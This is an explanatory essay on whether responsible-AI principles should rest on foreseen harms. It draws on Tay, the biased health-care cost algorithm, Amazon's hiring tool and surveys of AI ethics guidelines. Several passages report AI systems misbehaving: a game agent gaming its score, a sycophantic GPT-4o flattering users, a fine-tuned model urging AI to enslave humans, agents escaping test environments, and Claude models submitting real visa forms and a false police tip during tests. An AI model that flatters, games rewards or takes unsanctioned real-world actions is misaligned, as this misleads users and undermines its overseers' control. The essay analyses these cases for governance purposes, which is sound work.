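# Anticipating the harms of AI systems as a basis for governance principles

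## The claim that principles for AI should rest on foreseen harms

Principles for responsible AI are general statements about how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence, such as that it should be fair, safe or transparent. Companies, governments and international bodies have published dozens of sets. People usually defend such principles as a way to prevent harm, including unintended harm. Some researchers conclude from this that whoever writes the principles should work out in advance what could go wrong, and that the principles should take effect before it does.

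Microsoft's chatbot Tay is one of the best-known cases behind this claim. The company released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to learn from conversations with the public, but withdrew it in less than 24 hours after users taught it misogynist and racist phrases. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that two days after the release, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI* (Mikalef, Conboy and colleagues, 2022) counts Tay among the cases that led policymakers and researchers to ask how AI could follow "responsible" principles.

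At Microsoft, principles followed fairly directly from a harm. According to the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), a case study of the company, the response to the chatbot Tay led to the Responsible AI Principles that Microsoft established in 2018. In IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, answers worries about AI out of control by calling for "a set of design principles". Tay may not have been the only cause, though, because the six principles published in 2018 grew out of a first set that Microsoft dates to 2016, which left about two years for other events to influence the final list. Either way, the principles came after the harm. Those who argue from foresight think people can often write the principles first.

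### Principles, requirements and controls

Mikalef and colleagues describe responsible AI as a set of "normative declarations" about how people ought to develop, deploy and govern AI. Microsoft's six principles, for example, are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Such principles give a direction, but an engineer who reads that AI should be fair does not yet know what to build or test.

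A requirement is more definite. It is a condition that a system, or the people responsible for it, must satisfy. The international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines it broadly as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". A control is the means of meeting the requirement. The same standard defines it as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", which covers a filter that blocks slurs, a limit on who may use a service, or a review before release. A note to the definition says that controls do not always have the intended effect, so a company can have its controls in place and still cause the harm they were meant to prevent.

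Six years after Tay, Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its internal Responsible AI Standard, which shows how a company can turn a principle into steps for a product team. One of its fairness goals closely fits the Tay case. It says that systems that describe or depict people should minimise outputs that stereotype, demean or erase demographic groups. To meet this goal, the team must identify the groups most at risk, plan and carry out an evaluation with those groups in mind, reconsider the training data and the design, and publish information about the risks for customers. For the evaluation, Microsoft recommends red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke a system into bad behaviour. Red teaming reduces the risk only if the team acts on what it finds, and Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing demeaning outputs are less advanced than those for closing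 gaps in service quality between groups.

Writers do not consistently distinguish principles from requirements. The European Commission's expert group set out seven "requirements" in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), including transparency and accountability, which Microsoft lists as principles. The group also produced an assessment list so that developers could check their systems against all seven. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) treats the seven as a practical translation of broader principles, and the EU's AI Act as the law that builds on them. But transparency works as a requirement only once someone has decided who must disclose what, and to whom.

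*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers put responsible AI into practice. It finds many proposed mechanisms, such as audit logs, checks that run while a system is in use, and gates that block a release when it fails a test. However, many of the studies stop at a design or a prototype, and developers have been slow to adopt the mechanisms.

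Requirements also change faster than principles. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers 2025 and 2026, the company kept its six principles but rebuilt the standard under them, with separate chapters for AI developers and deployers. Foreseen harms are usually specific, such as strangers teaching a chatbot slurs, so they bear most directly on requirements and controls. It is less obvious whether they should also shape the principles.

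### Harm, hazard, incident and risk

Harm means damage that has occurred to the interests or rights of a person, a group, society or the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, has drawn up a vocabulary for events that involve AI. Its experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on the definitions, according to the OECD's summary, *Name it to tame it*.

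Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, give the definitions in full. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
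- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards because no harm occurred.

Under these definitions, Tay's tweets made it an incident, even though its users started the abuse. Perset and Aranda include hate speech under violations of rights, and they count misuse, deliberate or not, as a form of use. There was already a hazard before anyone had sent the chatbot a message, because the OECD definition covers a system's design, training and operating context, and Tay was designed to learn from strangers and operated on a public network.

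Risk is a possible harm for which someone can estimate both the likelihood and the severity. The OECD gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if many people live nearby because the consequences would be worse. ISO/IEC defines risk more loosely as any "effect of uncertainty", including beneficial effects. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood or the severity. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) give an example of uncertainty: experts may know that advanced AI can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become.

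Anticipation means thinking systematically about what could happen in order to prepare for it, and the idea has a longer history in responsible innovation. It demands less than prediction. Microsoft's *Prepare for responsible AI*, a training text that uses the chatbot Tay as its cautionary tale, likewise says that organisations cannot predict the future but have a responsibility to try to anticipate the unintended consequences of what they release. To anticipate Tay's trouble, a team would have needed to ask who was going to talk to the chatbot and what they might teach it, but not to know that users would attack it on its first day.

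Organizations usually record the harms they foresee in an impact assessment, which examines a system's likely effects on people and society. ISO/IEC requires the assessment to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. At Microsoft, reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year.

### The claim and the argument for it

Patrick Mikalef, Kieran Conboy, Jenny Eriksson Lundström and Aleš Popovič argue for foresight in their 2022 editorial introducing a journal's special issue on the "dark side" of AI. The citation index Scopus lists 308 works that cite the editorial. They observe that people propose responsible AI principles to prevent or reduce AI's negative effects, both intended and unintended. They add that principles can be "informed by negative or unintended outcomes of AI" and can "operate pre-emptively towards their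 appearance", meaning that people can study how AI goes wrong and have rules in place before it does.

They complain that the debate "often follows the latest headlines". They mention Facebook's software, which labelled people as primates, and Amazon's hiring tool, which was biased against women, and they connect such cases with the recent rise in concern about fairness among managers and data scientists. Publicity is a poor guide to harm. Technology had discriminated against people for many years, they point out, before the #MeToo movement and a wider awareness of discrimination brought scrutiny to it. They propose asking, for each principle, what goes wrong when people neglect it. This is useful for human oversight, because reviewers normally look at a system's unusual decisions and so can miss a fault that is present in every decision.

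A few famous cases cannot show how often headlines set the agenda, and databases of AI incidents would be a better test. But the pattern has continued. In December 2026, Régis and colleagues wrote that recent incidents in which AI agents from several leading companies escaped their testing environments had intensified discussion of AI risk and debate about slowing development.

The phrase "informed by negative or unintended outcomes" is ambiguous. It could mean outcomes that have already happened, as with Microsoft's speech recognition. A study in March 2020 found that speech-to-text products across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black and African American speakers as for white ones. Microsoft (2022) concluded that its testing before release had not taken enough account of how differently people speak. It wrote what it had learned into the standard, but the rules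 came in time only for later speakers.

The phrase could also mean outcomes that people have only imagined. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice service produces a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real speaker's. The company's reviewers could see how someone might use it to impersonate people. Microsoft restricted access, defined acceptable uses and added technical safeguards to ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the voice. It reports that these measures helped protect against misuse, though it gives no figures. Mikalef and colleagues want people to learn from both past and imagined outcomes, but their objection to headlines depends mostly on the imagined ones, since headlines already prompt people to learn from past harm.

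They concede that principles are "quite high-level and abstract" and give practitioners little guidance. They also criticise their own field for assuming that the dark side of technology is already known. Researchers look for bias, addiction or fake news because those labels exist, and may overlook a problem that has no label yet. Anyone who bases principles on foreseen harms may overlook such problems too.

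The editorial argues informally. A formal version of its argument would need four premises, each of which could be false.

1. **What justifies a principle is mainly the bad outcomes it prevents.** This is wrong if principles get most of their authority from somewhere else, such as duties that bind people whatever the outcome.
2. **People who make or use AI answer for the harms they could have foreseen, and not only for those they intended.** Without a workable standard for what someone could have foreseen, the premise has nothing to hold on to.
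3. **People can identify enough of these harms in advance.** A record in which the worst harms regularly took everyone by surprise would sink it.
4. **It is better to act on an identified harm than to wait for it.** The premise fails if early rules usually cost more than the harms they avert.

Therefore principles should be built on anticipation, and they should take effect early.

The argument does not require anyone to foresee every harm. How much foresight counts as "enough" in the third premise depends on how bad the missed harms are. The conclusion also has two parts, and someone could accept one without the other. They might agree that developers should think hard about future harms, but want them to use that thinking to prepare a quick response, with few restrictions beforehand. Microsoft already requires both prevention and response. Its teams must list the failures they can predict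 and, where possible, design the system to avoid them. They must also have a plan for failures that come to light only once the system is in use, including how long it would take to switch off a feature or roll back the whole system.

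## Intended, unintended, foreseen and unforeseeable outcomes

Peter Lee's apology for the chatbot Tay's "unintended" tweets made clear that Microsoft had not wanted them, but not whether anyone there had expected them. People can expect an outcome without aiming at it, as a dentist expects to cause pain, or aim at one without expecting it, as the buyer of a lottery ticket hopes to win. Better foresight changes only what people expect. The case for building principles on foreseen harms therefore depends on what share of unwanted outcomes happen because nobody expected them, rather than even though somebody did.

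### Why people fail to expect the results of their actions

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic analysis in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He pointed out that an unanticipated result may be welcome. He also warned that people claim afterwards to have intended what happened, like a rider who falls off a horse and says he was dismounting. He traced unanticipated results to five sources.

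The most obvious reason people fail to foresee outcomes is lack of knowledge. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model's answers then sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, which surprised the researchers. Merton added that gaining knowledge takes time and effort, so even sensible people act before they know everything they could find out.

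Merton's next source is error, and his main example is the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. The American property company Zillow bought houses at prices that its forecasting models helped to set. It gave up the business in November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in a single quarter, and admitted that prices had been far less predictable than it expected.

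People may also want an immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed may be an example. The company started favouring posts that drew comments and shares, partly to reverse a fall in how much users interacted, but this also rewarded posts that made people angry.

Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel so bound to act in a certain way that they do not consider the consequences. A developer who believes that fairness forbids any use of race may delete it from the data, and then be unable to check whether the system treats racial groups differently. The fifth source is a self-defeating public prediction. For example, forecasts that AI will replace radiologists could deter enough students from entering the field to cause a shortage of radiologists.

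The news feed also shows the limits of Merton's list. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage. According to the newspaper, Mark Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement. Facebook rejected the newspaper's portrayal of its motives. If the report is right, the anger that continued after the warnings was anticipated, though still unintended.

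Social scientists gradually replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended", as if the two meant the same. In *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that this change hid a large class of results that decision-makers foresee and do not want, but accept for the sake of something else. For example, a platform that installs a spam filter knows that it will delete some honest posts. The platform already anticipates this harm well enough. It still needs to decide how many deletions it will accept and what it owes the people who wrote the posts.

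### A table of aims and expectations

The table below sorts outcomes by whether the actor intended them and whether the actor foresaw them. It also divides unforeseen outcomes into foreseeable ones, which a careful actor in the same position could have expected, and unforeseeable ones, which nobody could have expected.

| | The actor aimed at it | The actor did not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor expected it** | A fraudster clones a voice to deceive a bank clerk, and it works | A spam filter deletes some honest posts |
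| **The actor did not expect it, but a careful actor could have** | A fraudster tries a crude fake without much hope, and it works because the bank has no checks | Tay repeats slurs that strangers taught it |
| **Nobody could have expected it** | A hobbyist tries an odd training method on a whim, and it works for reasons no one yet understands | Before 2025, a model trained on insecure code turns malicious in ordinary conversation |

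Anticipation helps most with unwanted outcomes that a careful actor could have foreseen. It can do little about outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. In those cases, people must rely on noticing the harm quickly and recovering from it. If the actor foresaw the harm and went ahead, more foresight helps only if it changes the decision.

The same event can belong in different places in the table for different people, most clearly in cases of misuse. The users who taught Tay to insult people intended and expected the insults, but Microsoft did not. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack, which is close to an admission that a careful company could have expected it. So although users intend misuse, the system's maker usually does not, and the useful question about the maker is whether it could have foreseen the misuse.

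What counts as foreseeable also changes with time. A careful developer in 2024 could hardly have foreseen the results on insecure code, but any developer who reads the research should know about them now. Merton's remark about the effort of acquiring knowledge applies to careful people too, so the standard, like the law of negligence, requires only a reasonable effort to find out.

### Whether a foreseen harm is as bad as an intended one

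A company that expects a harm and goes ahead may still argue that it did not intend it. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, gives this argument some support. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act is acceptable in itself, the person does not aim at the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

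The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill nearby civilians. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Under the doctrine, the first attack may be permissible, but the second is wrong because the civilians' deaths are the means to victory.

The condition about means excludes some excuses that technology companies might offer. When a spam filter deletes honest posts, the deletions are a side effect because they do not help it remove spam. But if an app earns advertising money because its users cannot stop looking at it, their compulsion is the means of making that money. Under the doctrine, the app's maker could not call the compulsion a side effect, even if the maker regretted it.

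Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the doctrine of double effect is wrong to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intention. A pilot who asks whether it is permissible to drop a bomb needs to know who will die and what the attack will achieve, and she thought it absurd to answer that it depends on the pilot's intention. T. M. Scanlon later developed the objection, arguing that intentions matter when we judge a person but seldom determine whether the act is permissible.

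On Thomas Nagel's account of intention, someone who aims at a harm adjusts their actions to bring it about. If civilians moved to a shelter, a pilot who meant to kill them to frighten the enemy would have a reason to follow them, while a pilot who only wanted to destroy a nearby factory would be relieved. The same test applies to companies. If users began to put an app down after ten minutes, a company that wanted to keep them on it would have a reason to redesign it so that they stayed longer, whereas the maker of a spam filter would be glad if it wrongly deleted fewer posts.

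Nagel's point shows why intention matters to anyone who must predict what a company will do next. It does not show that causing an expected harm is innocent, and Thomson is surely right that victims are no better off when nobody wished them ill. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, added to the doctrine that people who foresee a harm must try to reduce it, even if this requires some sacrifice. Under that condition, a company's lack of intent is at best half a defence, because the company must also be able to say what it did once it knew of the harm.

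### How a stand-in measure produces results nobody wanted

Many unintended outcomes of AI arise when developers want something they cannot measure directly, such as a helpful answer or a healthy patient, and have the system optimise something they can measure instead. People often call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

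A little algebra shows how the trouble starts. Let the measure *M* be the sum of the true value *V* and an error *E*. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent, follow bell curves and have an average of zero. If someone picks a candidate that scores *m*, its expected true value is

*m* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)),

where "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If both variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 is really worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. The harder people select for a high score, the more error they select along with the value.

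In this simple case the true value still rises with the score, but it can fall when the system has ways of increasing *E* directly. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game. It was rewarded for points, on the assumption that scoring points would go with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average about 20% more than human players. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, but the training took only the score into account.

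### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a stand-in measure that harmed people comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

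The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest medical need. The algorithm instead used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and turned that prediction into a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The algorithm did not use race.

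Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, using records from a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year. They appeared less sick because they had received less care, for reasons that probably included difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of doctors, and how doctors treated them. The error *E* was systematically lower for Black patients, so every selection by cost worked against them as a group.

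The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those the programme would automatically consider rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's makers could have tested it thoroughly and still missed the bias, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The bias appeared only when someone compared the scores with patients' health. Anyone with the data could have made that comparison, and American researchers had documented unequal access to care for decades, so the bias was foreseeable even though the makers seem not to have foreseen it. Other developers seem to have missed it too, since using cost as a stand-in for need was common throughout the industry.

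The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. Obermeyer's team and the company then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This improvement required reconsidering what the algorithm should predict, but no better method of prediction.

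### Harms that come from interaction

A person could find the fault in the health-care algorithm by studying the algorithm and its data. Some harms, however, cannot be traced to a single faulty component. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that discrimination, exclusion and distorted markets often emerge from the interaction of models, data practices, institutional incentives and users, "none of which may be problematic in isolation".

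Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that a qualified person is rejected by all ten employers is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program and it always judges an applicant the same way, the chance is one in ten. An audit at any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in experiments that systems which share training data tend to fail the same people.

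In the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another. According to American regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The exchange where the investor traded played down the program's part in the crash. On the regulators' account, though, a rule that would have been harmless in a calm market became dangerous because of how other machines responded to it.

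Paz concludes that regulators cannot solve this with better risk assessments, because risk belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines, not to any one system. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no data. He also recommends that, before adopting a rule, regulators simulate how companies and users might react to it. This advice is useful only if some emergent harms can be anticipated. For example, someone who knows that the ten employers all use the same program can easily foresee their problem.

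Perhaps none of the employers knows this. Each could take all reasonable care and still have no reason to expect the harm, while a regulator with records from all ten could foresee it. Whether this kind of harm is foreseeable depends less on how carefully each company thinks than on whether anyone has information from all of them.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Real cases seldom fit the table as neatly as its examples do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users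 a week at the time.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a stand-in for whether an answer helped, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that please them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If that early assessment is right, the update involved both a stand-in measure and a small case of harm from changes interacting.

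Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the model to flatter users, but it is harder to say what the company expected. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". However, no test before release measured it. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company put more trust in the users' reactions and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

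So OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm, but not that this update would cause it. The table has no separate category for such cases, which are probably common. It would be unfair to say that the company accepted the model's flattery, because it thought its tests had gone well. But the outcome was clearly foreseeable. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A careful developer who added a signal from users' approval in 2025 therefore had good reason to test for sycophancy.

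In its defence, OpenAI says that it cannot predict every problem, and that a year earlier it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A company would also release little if it delayed every release that made a tester uneasy. These points are a stronger defence for the effects on vulnerable users than for the flattery itself, because the company already had a written principle against sycophancy but no control to enforce it. After the withdrawal, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

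### Visa applications from a test

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its Claude models had taken during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one kind as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company did not name the organisations involved. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the forms were applications for temporary visas on the US State Department's public website, one submitted in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the models submitted them after practice environments had failed to load.

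These cases look more like near misses than incidents in the OECD's sense, which requires harm. None of the 20 applications had been processed when reviewers found them, and Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". Whether the model itself intended anything is a separate dispute that need not be settled to use the table, because people at Anthropic designed the tests and gave the model access to the live web.

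The testers plainly did not aim to send the State Department false applications. Whether they expected that it could happen depends on how they meant to keep the forms from being sent. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the model submitted forms "instead of stopping before submission". If the testers had told the model to stop there, they had thought of the danger and relied on an instruction that turned out to be too weak. If they had relied on the practice websites to keep the forms from going anywhere, they may not have thought of it. The outcome was foreseeable in either case, because websites often fail to load and a careful tester would ask what a model with access to the real internet will do when the practice site is missing.

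The August applications were more foreseeable than the one in May. Anderson reports that on 18 July another Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 30 July Anthropic published a report on cybersecurity incidents in its evaluations, which it considers much more serious than the forms. But Anthropic may not have known about the first visa application when the others followed, since EconoTimes writes that reviews of the models' transcripts revealed the wider pattern only later. How much a company can foresee therefore depends partly on how soon it reviews these transcripts.

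Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A rule against submitting visa forms would have dealt only with the harm now known. Without live web access, a model under test cannot submit visa forms, send tips to the police, or do anything else on a real website, including things no tester has yet thought of.

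## How harms give rise to principles

The first premise of the argument for foresight is that a principle is justified mainly by the bad outcomes it prevents. If so, people who know about a harm should be able to work out a principle from it, and then rules specific enough for an engineer to follow. A recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned is a good test, because people who knew the project explained how it went wrong.

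### From a harm to a control

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the tool. Amazon began work on it in 2014. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular job or location, and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

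The path from this harm to a safeguard has five steps:

1. The harm: a qualified woman gets fewer stars than an equally qualified man and loses the chance of an interview.
2. The interest or right damaged: her interest in getting the job, and her right to the same treatment as a man.
3. The principle: AI ought to treat people fairly.
4. The requirement: the tool must not recommend women at a much lower rate than men.
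5. The control: before recruiters see any ratings, someone compares the two rates and withholds the ratings if the gap is too large.

It is unclear whether the harm in the first step happened. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they looked at the tool's recommendations. If no woman lost a job opportunity because of the tool, it was only a hazard in the OECD's terms. The other four steps would be the same, so people can work out the principle before anyone is harmed.

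The second step depends on a value judgement. The data can show that women got fewer stars, but not that this wronged them. A recruiting tool should give fewer stars to people who cannot do the job, and nobody calls that discrimination. People who call the women's lower scores discrimination must already believe that sex, unlike lack of skill, is a bad reason for a low score.

The fourth step leaves even more to decide. Suppose that 800 men and 200 women apply, and the tool recommends 80 of the men and 10 of the women. That is 10% of the men but only 5% of the women. The tool would fail a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, which says each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But suppose also that only 200 of the men and 25 of the women were qualified, and that the tool recommended only qualified applicants. It then recommended 40% of the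 qualified applicants of each sex, and would pass a test that compares only those applicants. Both tests are reasonable readings of "fair". The second also needs someone to decide who is qualified, and if the company bases that decision on its past hiring, it reintroduces the old bias.

Amazon at first went almost straight from the harm to a control. It edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. A requirement about recommendation rates would have covered those other ways too.

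The same case also supports other principles. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Dastin's sources said it was shut down for this lack of reliability. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that applicants might never know an employer was using such software, which is a reason for transparency. A harm can therefore suggest several principles, and people must choose which to write down.

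### From a principle back to harms

People can also start from a principle and ask what goes wrong if it is neglected, as Mikalef and colleagues do in *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI*. Their research agenda covers eight principles. The table gives examples based on that agenda, phrased as questions.

| Principle | Question | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | What happens if a small bias affects someone early in a career? | The person misses training and promotion, and the rest of the career may never happen |
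| Transparency | What happens if nobody can explain this decision? | Nobody can find the stage of the project where the error arose, so it continues |
| Accountability | What happens if nobody knows who answers for a bad result? | Business and technical staff each leave the checks to the other |
| Robustness and safety | What happens if someone tampers with the training data? | An attacker can make the system err on purpose |
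| Data governance | What happens if people reuse the data for another purpose? | A Danish health project with approval to collect data on four diseases expanded and then collapsed, along with its lawful functions |
| Laws and regulations | What happens if the rules are vague? | Organisations break them by accident, or avoid useful AI for fear of the law |
| Human oversight | What happens if reviewers reject every unusual decision? | They also reject unusual decisions that were right |
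| Societal well-being | What happens if an automated public service makes mistakes? | Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically calculated and collected supposed welfare debts, caused severe distress to citizens and agency staff |

The Danish and Australian cases had already happened, so these questions partly help people organise what they already know. The example about careers doesn't depend on a past case, and it changes what an employer should test. An audit of a single hiring round would rate a bias against new graduates and a bias against people near retirement as equally serious, although the first could cost someone decades of earnings and the second perhaps a last bonus.

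*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies include this kind of reasoning in their internal audits. Before a company releases a system, auditors would analyse the risk that it will fail to meet each of the company's declared principles.

The method would probably have worked at Amazon. In 2014 the team could have asked what would happen if the hiring tool were unfair to women, and then counted how many of the résumés in its training data came from men. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, explains that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. But people ask that question only if fairness is already one of their listed principles, so the harms this method can find depend on which principles people usually write down.

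### What surveys of principles found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried to collect all the ethical guidelines for AI that organisations had published. They started from four web pages that listed such documents, searched Google, followed references, and added new documents until 23 April 2019, ending with 84. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in them, and two researchers then grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles.

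Eleven principles appeared across the 84 documents, but none appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Doing good appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

These results partly support the first premise. Most documents that gave a reason for transparency presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and only a few connected it with democracy. More documents called for avoiding harm than for doing good, which Jobin and colleagues partly attribute to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight. But organisations publish the reasons they expect to persuade readers, and these may not be what justifies the principle. Some documents also described privacy as a right, which is not obviously a claim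 about outcomes.

The counts also show that working in reverse, from principles to harms, would have missed some harms. The harms discussed in the documents were mostly discrimination, invasion of privacy and bodily injury. Someone who took a typical list of principles from 2019 and asked what would happen if each one failed would probably never have considered how much electricity AI would use.

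For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center selected 36 prominent documents from different regions and kinds of organisation and sorted their contents into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, while human control and human values each appeared in 69%. The apparent disagreement with Jobin and colleagues over whether any principle is universal probably comes from Fjeld's smaller, hand-picked sample and broader themes. Nearly two-thirds of the documents referred to human rights, but only five used them as their framework.

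Larger reviews found no greater consensus. Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found no principle common to all of them, and sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents.

### How the principles have changed since

Most of these documents are older than ChatGPT, so the surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, is still in use because governments have revised it. It is not legally binding, but 47 jurisdictions have endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. In the current text, from May 2024, the five principles are:

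- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, among them fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

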